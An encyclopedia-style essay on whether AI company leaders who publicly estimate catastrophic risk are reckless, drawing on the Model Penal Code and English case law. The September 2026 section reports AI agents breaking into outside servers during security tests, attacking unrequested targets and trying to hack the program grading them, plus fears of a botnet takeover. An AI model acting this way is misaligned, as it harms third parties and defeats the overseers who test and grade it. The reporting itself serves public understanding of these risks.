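# Public acknowledgment of catastrophic risk by AI leaders as evidence of recklessness

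## The charge of recklessness and the ideas it rests on

Several heads of leading artificial intelligence companies have said publicly that the technology they build could cause human extinction or a disaster of similar size, and some have estimated the probability. Critics say that continuing to build it is reckless because the leaders are knowingly exposing everyone else to a grave danger. Defenders answer that the danger exists whoever builds the technology, and that careful builders reduce it. The dispute mostly concerns the *frontier companies*, those that build the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

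People in the field have argued about this for years, but much of the public first encountered the argument in one week of September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability. The post had drawn more than 150 million views by the time *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported on it two days later. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic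 did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that OpenAI had meanwhile begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than anything it had released. Both companies had taken steps to pause some training while they investigated incidents in which their models acted without permission during security tests, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. To convey how this sounded outside the industry, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not know how to make it safe.

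### The charge in five steps

Some people immediately drew the conclusion that the magazine Current Affairs put in a headline, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, accused the companies of "rushing recklessly ahead", although he doubts that the systems in question can become superintelligent. He worries instead about software agents with hacking tools that run for days without supervision. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already put it more harshly in February, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that private companies were playing "Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He was criticizing governments for allowing this. But he also said in the same interview, as reported by Courthouse News, that the heads of the biggest AI companies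 understand the danger.

These are different accusations, and the headline version gets from a belief to a prohibition in one move. Spelled out, the charge against the leaders has five steps:

1. The leaders believe that their technology carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. They act in ways that create or increase that risk.
3. The risk falls on people who have not agreed to bear it.
4. Nothing sufficient justifies imposing it on them.
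5. So the leaders are reckless.

The conclusion depends on all four steps before it, and defenders have an objection to each, so each step should be tested separately.

The charge of recklessness assumes that AI leaders believe the danger is real. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported a common suspicion that the companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours incumbents. Its reporters, after months of conversations with dozens of insiders, thought the fear was sincere. But a charge against the leaders needs their own words, or equally good evidence of what they think. Coxon and Hubinger are researchers, and Coxon's testimony that executives voice fear in private and soften it for the press is second-hand.

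The second step can fail even though these companies build the systems they warn about. Building a dangerous system can lower the total danger if a less responsible developer would otherwise build it. Nolan reported that Coxon attributed roughly this theory to Anthropic's staff, who believe that no rival will act as responsibly and that they should therefore build it first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, describes developers who race while worried as stuck in a collective action problem, where each does what seems best given what the others are doing and all end up worse off. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him.

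Coxon's position on consent was more careful than the slogan about gambling. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it rather than fake, and he said that private companies should not be making this decision alone. This last objection would hold even if the gamble were a good one. A defender could reply that elected governments know what the companies are doing and have let them do it, though on Russell's view this shows only that governments have failed at their job.

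The charge depends mostly on its fourth step. The industry promises large gains in medicine and productivity. It also points to less careful rivals and to the hope that powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expressed that hope in a post two days before Coxon resigned. Nolan reported that Pachocki also favoured a slower pace and binding rules for all companies in the same post.

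Another objection is that Coxon produced no evidence. Forlini complained that his post named no project, decision or document, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz asked for "specific instances of that negligence". The complaint is fair if Coxon was alleging a hidden lapse. But the charge of recklessness rests on an *acknowledged risk*, one whose creator has said, in public or on record, that they believe it exists. It is already public that the companies are building frontier models and that their staff fear the result. Leaked documents would help answer the narrower question of how careful the companies have been in practice.

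### What p(doom) means

In this debate, *p(doom)* is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began among AI researchers and in an online community devoted to rational thinking, and it reached newspapers in 2023. People define it differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, says that "doom" usually covers extinction, permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilisation, and notes that there is no standard method for calculating the figure. Estimates also use different time frames, and some give the chance of catastrophe *if* someone builds superintelligence, while others give the overall chance.

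One person's p(doom) can vary widely depending on what counts as doom. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in that time. He could honestly have reported either 20 or 46 percent as his p(doom). He warned readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit, because his answer changed from day to day.

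Surveys have the same problem. In a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, but 10 percent when the question specified humans losing control of advanced systems. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The difference must come from the wording or from who happened to answer.

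*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists expert estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe that range from 0 to almost 100 percent. It reports that industry leaders put the probability at about 10 to 25 percent, yet "stay firmly on the path of unabated AI development". Some of the disagreement among experts may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them had encountered few of the field's core ideas.

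A p(doom) of 10 percent is very different from a measured failure rate for an aircraft part. Inside a laboratory, Axios noted, it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. That uncertainty probably doesn't help the leaders much, since not knowing whether a car's brakes will hold is no reason to drive it. It does help them that p(doom) describes the whole world's prospects and leaves out how much danger any one company adds. A leader can consistently believe that p(doom) is 20 percent and that it would be higher if the company closed tomorrow.

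### Four grades of fault

How much blame a person deserves for taking a risk depends partly on what was in their mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American legislatures writing criminal law, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that this order runs from most to least culpable. The drafters wanted the four terms to replace older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly" that had no fixed meaning.

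An example from the teaching site LawShelf shows the difference between the top two grades, purpose and knowledge. Wilma bombs a plane to kill two passengers, and all hundred people aboard die. She kills the two purposely. She kills the other ninety-eight knowingly, because she does not want them to die but knows that they will. Neither grade fits the AI leaders. Few people think the leaders want a catastrophe, and the code requires practical certainty for knowledge of a result. A leader who puts the odds of disaster at one in ten, or one in four, thinks it will probably not happen.

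A car with failing brakes is a more useful example for the lower two, recklessness and negligence. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses it to distinguish them. The reckless driver knows the brakes are bad, and the negligent driver has never bothered to have them checked. Two more drivers are worth adding to the example.

Suppose four drivers each take out a car with faulty brakes. The first had the car serviced last week, but the mechanic missed the fault. This driver could not reasonably have known about the brakes and is not to blame. The second has skipped every service for years and turns up the radio to cover a grinding noise. This is *negligence*, which means failing to notice or guard against a risk when a reasonable person would have. The third has read a mechanic's warning about the brakes and takes the car out anyway, for fun. This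 is *recklessness*, which means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm. The fourth has read the same warning but has a dying passenger and no other way to reach a hospital. This driver also takes the risk consciously, but it may be justifiable and therefore not reckless.

A joyrider and someone driving a passenger to hospital may both know that their car has a dangerous fault, and they put a child on a pedestrian crossing in equal danger. Most people would still call only the joyrider reckless, because recklessness requires the risk to be unjustifiable. An AI leader who admits that the technology could be catastrophic cannot plead ignorance, as a driver could if a mechanic had missed the fault. But the admission does not settle whether the risk is justified, which is the main point of disagreement between the companies' critics and defenders.

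Small changes to the hospital case shift the verdict. Perhaps the driver could have called an ambulance, or driven slowly with the horn sounding. Perhaps she had ignored the brakes for months, or is charging the passenger a fortune. The verdict on AI companies similarly depends on whether they could slow down, what precautions they take, how far they were responsible for starting the race they now cite, and what they stand to earn. Their emergency is also harder to verify than a passenger's bleeding, because it rests partly on a forecast of what other companies would do. There is also no sharp line where acceptable risk ends. Every car journey exposes other people to some danger, as Clatterbuck and colleagues point out, and while driving 30 miles an hour over the limit counts as reckless, driving 15 over may or may not.

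The ladder has critics. Antill, in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, contrasts it with a view widespread among philosophers, on which blame depends on how well a person's thinking responds to reasons. By that standard, the driver who turned up the radio might be no less blameworthy than the joyrider if he did so because he didn't care about other people's safety. The point has some force for AI, since a company head who dismisses the danger without looking into it should not automatically be judged less blameworthy than one who has looked and is frightened.

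### Justification, excuse and the law

The hospital driver has a *justification*, a reason that makes an act right or permissible despite its harm or risk. An *excuse* is a reason that lessens or removes blame for an act that was still wrong. If the passenger were a gunman ordering the trip for no good purpose, instead of someone dying, the driver would have only an excuse. The trip would wrongly endanger everyone else on the road, but few people would blame the driver much for making it.

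The philosopher J. L. Austin drew a similar distinction in *A Plea for Excuses* (1961), where to justify an act is to deny that it was wrong, and to excuse it is to deny that the person was responsible for it. The encyclopedia entry *Justification* gives three questions that lawyers ask in order: whether the act violated a valid norm, whether the violation was justified, and whether the person is accountable for it. Excuses come up only at the third. Baron remarks in *Excuses, Excuses* on how hard it has been to agree on where the line between justification and excuse lies. Duress is usually an excuse, but according to the companion entry *Excuse*, some cases of acting under threat might instead count as justified, as a choice of the lesser evil.

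AI companies' replies to the charge often mix justifications with excuses. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, writing in a personal capacity, gave two reasons why developers keep going: commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Fear of competitors, if well founded, could be a justification, since going ahead might then be better for everyone. Commercial pressure is at most an excuse, because it cannot make it right to endanger the public. It is a weak excuse for executives who chose the business and profit from it.

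Stanciuc described the companies' position as a trap rather than hypocrisy, because nobody involved believes that stopping alone would work. Such a trap could take two forms. If stopping alone really would make matters worse, then continuing is justified and needs no excuse, and the fourth step of the charge fails. If stopping alone would help but would require a sacrifice that most people could not bring themselves to make, then continuing is wrong, though perhaps forgivable, and the fourth step still stands.

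The charge of recklessness here is about moral blame, which is separate from legal liability even where the vocabulary is the same. In the *Model Penal Code*, recklessness is a state of mind that attaches to the elements of a defined offence. Without such an offence nobody can be convicted, however badly they have behaved, and a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* explains that the standard civil remedies aim to make good the victim's loss, and that being found to have committed a civil wrong does not in itself reflect badly on a person in the way a criminal conviction does. A company could therefore owe damages even if nobody in it deserves much blame, and a leader could be seriously to blame even if no court has the power to say so.

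Moral blame also does not require an accident. A joyrider who gets home without hitting anyone was still reckless. But a claim for damages generally requires a loss, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to bring one.

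## What AI leaders have said about catastrophe

The charge of recklessness starts from what AI leaders believe, and their own statements are the most direct evidence of those beliefs. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, opened a blog post by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He and his co-founders formally set up OpenAI almost a year later, according to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a review of technology executives' statements up to late 2024.

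### Altman's changing tone

In June 2015, while he was helping to found OpenAI, Altman said that "AI will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. It is hard to know how seriously to take the remark, which sounds like a joke. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also quotes him as saying "sort of lead". The blog post is better evidence because Altman had time to choose his words.

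In 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, Altman was still warning of "lights out for all of us". Writing about the risks of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), loosely AI that can match people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, he said OpenAI would proceed as if they were "existential". In testimony to the US Senate that year, he urged lawmakers to introduce federal licensing and outside audits. By asking for licensing, he acknowledged a danger but not how large it was.

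His tone then softened. In November 2023 he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In a September 2024 essay he did not mention extinction, and as Obsolete noted, the only downside he specified was upheaval in the job market. In 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". That year he also told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, which was nearly the opposite of his advice to the Senate two years earlier. OpenAI, however, still called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" in a November 2025 update that the Future of Life Institute quotes, and wrote that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them.

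### The extinction statement and the first estimates

AI leaders came closest to a joint admission in May 2023, in a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Several of their co-founders and colleagues also signed, including Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and DeepMind's Shane Legg. Two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI signed too, but the Institute does not list Musk himself.

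The sentence commits its signatories to less than people sometimes assume. It gives no probability or date, and it doesn't call on anyone to stop building. An honest signatory has to believe the danger is real, but could put the chance of extinction at only one in a thousand, since that would still be an enormous risk by the standards of public policy.

Musk has been warning about AI for longer than the others. He called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In September 2023 he told senators that there was "some chance – above zero" that AI would kill everyone. In 2024, after founding xAI, he said at a summit in Saudi Arabia that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad".

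Hassabis has been less specific, and the Institute's compilation includes no probability from him. He said the world must take AI's risks "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change", and in 2025 he compared AI to nuclear energy, which can do good but could also be "terribly destructive". He has also said that he is very worried about AI systems that deceive people, and that AGI is only a "handful of years away". By contrast, Sundar Pichai, his superior at Google, said at a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out.

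Amodei told Congress in 2023 that within two or three years AI could make it possible to create biological weapons. In 2025 he spoke of threats to millions of lives, and he told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is more guarded than that figure might suggest. It concerns what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once. He thought such systems might be only a year or two away, and wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". But he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and warned that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." Axios' *Behind the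 Curtain* (2026), published the same day, summed up the essay more starkly as a warning of imminent, civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and well.

In January, Amodei also wrote that there was a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be right, but that it would take "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Eight months later, he decided that such evidence existed.

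### September 2026

Much of that evidence came from the summer's security tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to use. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

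In the third post of his seven-post resignation thread on 8 September, Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. To explain why they keep building it, he said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but stayed in the race because they distrusted rivals. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and said that trying to solve alignment quickly should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists.

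Coxon knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic. The blogger paddo (2026), citing the Daily Caller in *I Agree With Jacob*, writes that Coxon joined Anthropic in July 2026, which would mean he spent nearly all of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. He also trained models and did not work on alignment. His account of what people at Anthropic believe would be weak evidence on its own.

Hubinger replied to Coxon within an hour and a half. Screenshots in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) show that he was answering the third post, about what people in the industry believe. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He then gave his estimate of more than 10 percent. News reports tended to say that he had agreed with Coxon, which is true but too broad, because he did not endorse the charge of irresponsibility. He wrote that he believed Anthropic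 was trying its best, although he did not think it was clearly on track to solve the problem.

Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had worked at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if people build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. Politicians soon began to use these statements. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quoted Senator Bernie Sanders, who was about to propose a pause on AI development, as saying that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity".

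Unlike these people, Amodei runs a company. On Saturday 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which begins with the benefits of AI and his own reasons for wanting them soon: his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of those benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that "building it too fast is reckless". Anthropic had looked for a middle way in what he calls a *race to the top*, using commercial success and example to make rivals adopt safer practices. He now thought that this was not enough and that companies had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

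Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. He wrote that, left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei thought equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet through a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He expected this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He wrote that every frontier company should behave as if the incident had been its own.

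His plan had three parts. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits on the pace of unchecked progress, which would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

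Amodei has said that slowing down in 2023, when many people were asking for it, would have left researchers with nothing useful to do with the time. He compared studying the models of that period for dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and attack, he argued, so researchers can learn from them, and an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This is a reasonable point about research, but a weaker reply to people who wanted a pause for other reasons, such as giving governments time to catch up. Amodei himself now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

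Amodei called it reckless to build too fast, and he said that the industry, including Anthropic, must slow down. Together, those claims imply that continuing at the summer's pace would be reckless, and critics can hold Anthropic's later conduct to its chief executive's standard. He did not say that Anthropic had been building too fast, though his sentence about recklessness is easy to read as a confession. He said that the company had tried to put caution before speed and that the events of the last few months had changed his mind.

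The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also said, in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that "For too long the industry lied" about the risks. paddo considered the agreement hollow, because Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models while Amodei insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The two men did differ, but by less than that comparison suggests. Coxon had welcomed the prospect of pacing agreements between American companies, which is roughly the second part of Amodei's plan, and had said a ban might be needed to prevent a global race.

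Altman had already told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly together with other companies, according to a report relayed on 11 September by The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). After Amodei's essay appeared, he promised to match the commitment on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. He wrote on X that pacing did not mean stopping, but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be." According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he acknowledged that the shift would have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

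Amodei and Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. Amodei said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole "if managed poorly". Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both asked governments to set safeguards, and Altman argued that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on the subject, told the council that the companies themselves admit catastrophic risks, and he called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

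Governments disagreed on how to respond. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were telling the world in stark terms that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and that they were right. The US government, which has the most direct power over OpenAI and Anthropic, rejected their leaders' request for international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global rules. China's ambassador emphasised each country's freedom to choose its own technology, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

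Neither leader has backed away from these statements since. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that on 30 November Altman called for limits on how intelligent superintelligence can become relative to people, though he also thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Amodei called for a "speed limit" the same day and announced a delay to Anthropic's next model.

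### What each warning refers to

The table sets out the main statements. A dash means that the speaker gave no figure or period with the warning.

| Speaker | Date | Event described | Probability | Time span | What the company was doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | February 2015 | End of humanity's "continued existence" | — ("probably the greatest threat") | — | OpenAI did not yet exist |
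| Altman | June 2015 | "The end of the world" | "Probably, most likely" | — | Altman was co-founding OpenAI |
| Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | May 2023 | Extinction | — | — | All three companies were building frontier models |
| Musk | September 2023 | AI kills everyone | "Above zero" | — | xAI was newly founded |
| Musk | 2024 | AI "goes bad" | 10–20% | — | xAI was developing its own models |
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | — | Anthropic was developing Claude |
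| Hassabis | 2025 | AI proves "terribly destructive" | — | — | Google DeepMind was working towards AGI |
| Amodei | January 2026 | "Real danger" from powerful AI | — | Powerful AI possibly 1–2 years away | Anthropic was selling Claude to businesses |
| Hubinger (head of alignment science) | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Next decade | Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion |
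| Amodei | September 2026 | AI agents take over the internet | — | 6–12 months | As above |
| Altman | September 2026 | Humanity loses control of the future | — | — | OpenAI was training a stronger model and preparing a share sale |

Hubinger's row is the only one with a definite event, a percentage and a deadline, and he does not run a company. His ten-year deadline runs to 2036. Coxon wrote that people in the industry think AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, or about 2030, and gave no probability. Combining the two statements into a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030 would misreport both.

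Amodei's 25 percent can be misread in a similar way, as a probability of extinction. He was giving the odds of things going "really, really badly", which would include extinction but might also include a permanent dictatorship or a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. The dangers he discusses in his September essay include economic disruption as well as loss of control. His probability of extinction could be far below 25 percent, but readers cannot tell from the remark how far. Musk's figure is just as ambiguous, yet Axios listed both numbers alongside estimates of human extinction.

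"Catastrophe" is an even looser term. When Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage, his example was a botnet causing losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be terrible but which civilisation would survive.

A one-in-four chance that things go really badly for the whole world is a substantial risk even if none of the bad outcomes is extinction, so the charge of recklessness doesn't depend on the strongest wording. But the gain needed to justify the risk depends heavily on whether the loss would be money, millions of lives or all human life.

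### Leaders who deny the risk

These warnings come from a small part of the industry. Obsolete found in late 2024 that Musk was the only serving head of a very large technology company to have said explicitly that AI threatened human existence. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, said he had never worried about the technology, and compared it to a microwave oven. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, although his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement.

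The firmest denials came from Meta. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". In 2024 he was more specific, saying that nothing he or others would be working on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk. He described AI deception as a longer-term, theoretical problem and said he worried more about a hostile government or an untrustworthy company getting hold of very powerful AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of an existential threat "complete B.S." in October 2024. He said he wanted to see the hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before worrying about superintelligence. Less than two years later, Meta reported that one of its models had got around another company's security.

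Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, another Chinese company, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

A leader who sincerely believes there is no danger is not consciously taking a risk, so the charge of recklessness does not apply to Zuckerberg or Huang in the same way as it does to Amodei or Altman. Whether Zuckerberg and Huang are negligent depends on whether a reasonable person in their position, with the same models to examine and the same warnings from rivals, would have believed there was a danger.

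## When knowing about a risk makes taking it reckless

The driver with a dying passenger knew the brakes were bad but might not have been reckless. Legal systems differ on what recklessness requires besides awareness. Their definitions are useful for moral judgement too, because lawyers have had to decide in real cases what a person must have had in mind to deserve blame for taking a risk.

Three hypothetical executives run companies that are about to train equally powerful AI systems. Each believes their company's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Anna thinks nothing justifies that risk, but goes ahead because she will make a fortune. Ben thinks the risk is justified, and he reached that view only after experts with no stake in his company had tried hard to find fault with it. Carla also thinks it is justified, but she reached that view by welcoming every argument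 for going ahead and finding some reason to dismiss every argument against it.

Most people would blame Anna most and Ben least. It is harder to say how much to blame Carla, who sincerely thinks she is doing the right thing.

### The American criminal definition

Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code*, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given the nature and degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knew about. The code's definition of negligence is almost identical but does not require awareness of the risk.

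The word "consciously" leaves open how specific the awareness has to be. Simons (2022), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, describes a Colorado case about a drunk driver who hit a car with several children in it. He had not known they were there, but the court found enough evidence of recklessness because he had disregarded the risk that any car on the road that night might be carrying children. By the same reasoning, an AI executive would not need to foresee how a catastrophe would happen to be reckless. Simons worries that this approach could make nearly every careless driver reckless, since everyone knows that distracted driving is dangerous. Anna, Ben and Carla know more about the risk than those drivers do, because each has a particular system in mind and an estimate of its danger.

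Saying that the estimate is only a guess may not help an executive. Simons suggests that people who know they have little idea how large a risk is could count as conscious of a substantial risk, at least if they realise it could well be substantial.

The code gives no figure for "substantial". Simons writes that it could mean a fixed threshold, such as 5 percent, whatever the harm, or one that varies with the seriousness of the harm and the weakness of the reason for risking it. The Colorado Supreme Court held in 2000 that the size of the harm counts. Its example was someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The risk of death is substantial even though the chance is no more than one in six.

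A 10 percent chance of catastrophe is substantial whether the test is a fixed probability or also weighs how serious the harm would be. The choice of test matters more for a leader who puts the chance of human extinction at one in a thousand. Under a fixed threshold of 5 percent, that leader could be negligent at most, despite knowing about the risk and announcing it. If the seriousness of the harm counts, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is substantial.

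Courts have also disagreed about people who know that an activity is dangerous but trust their own skill. In a New York case that Simons describes, a man who claimed he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab them harmlessly killed someone by putting three knives and a hatchet into their chest. New York's highest court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider negligent homicide as well as reckless manslaughter, because the man might not have perceived the risk. But a Texas court upheld a reckless manslaughter verdict after a "quick-draw" contest between a knife and a loaded gun, and apparently thought it irrelevant whether the defendant had considered the risk minimal. A company head who admits that AI is dangerous in general but is confident that the company's system is safe would be in a similar position.

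Knowingly taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is "unjustifiable." The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the drafters of the *Model Penal Code*, who wrote in 1955 that a surgeon may perform an operation he knows is very likely to be fatal if he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon is not reckless, even though he knows the risk is far greater than 10 percent. Test pilots also knowingly fly aircraft that may crash, but they mostly endanger themselves, so they are a less useful comparison for AI.

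The code largely leaves jurors to decide what counts as a gross deviation. Its drafters conceded that there was "no way to state this value judgment that does not beg the question", and they wanted jurors to weigh everything and decide whether the conduct deserved condemnation. So the code contains no formula that could settle the argument about AI.

*Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard* criticises American definitions for merging the question of whether the law prohibits a risk with the question of whether a person is culpable for disregarding it. People often do the same when they argue about AI companies. Critics say that nobody should take such a risk, and defenders reply that the leaders are sincere and careful, but both could be right because the first claim is about the risk and the second is about the people taking it.

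The word "disregards" may also matter, because New York's highest court reasoned in 1999 that people who take steps to avert a risk have not disregarded it. The court decided that an employer was not guilty of reckless endangerment over a dangerous pressurised water pipe because it had consulted city officials and warned workers to keep away. Simons notes that this is less clear when someone reduces a risk but knows that the remaining risk is still substantial. The executives are in that position if their 10 percent is the risk that remains after all their precautions.

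### English law from *Cunningham* to *R v G*

English judges have changed their minds about whether recklessness requires awareness of the risk. In *R v Cunningham* (1957), a man tore out a gas meter to steal the money inside, and the escaping gas partly suffocated a neighbour. The Court of Appeal held that to convict him of acting "maliciously", the jury had to find that he had at least foreseen that kind of harm and gone on regardless. Taken literally, this test also covers a surgeon who operates knowing that the patient might be harmed, because it does not require the risk to be unreasonable.

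In *R v Caldwell* (1981), the case of a drunk man who set fire to the hotel where he worked, the House of Lords widened the definition of recklessness. People who created an obvious risk of damage could now be reckless if they recognised the risk and carried on, or if they gave it no thought. *Recklessness Redefined*, a critique of the decision, said that at face value it was a "slap-happy repudiation" of the concept judges had been developing, because it brought inadvertent negligence back into recklessness.

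The unfairness of the wider test became obvious in the case of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who set fire to some newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire caused about £1 million of damage. As Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* reports, everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised the fire might spread. But under *Caldwell*, the judge had to tell the jury to consider what a reasonable man would have seen, with no allowance for the boys' age, and the jury convicted them.

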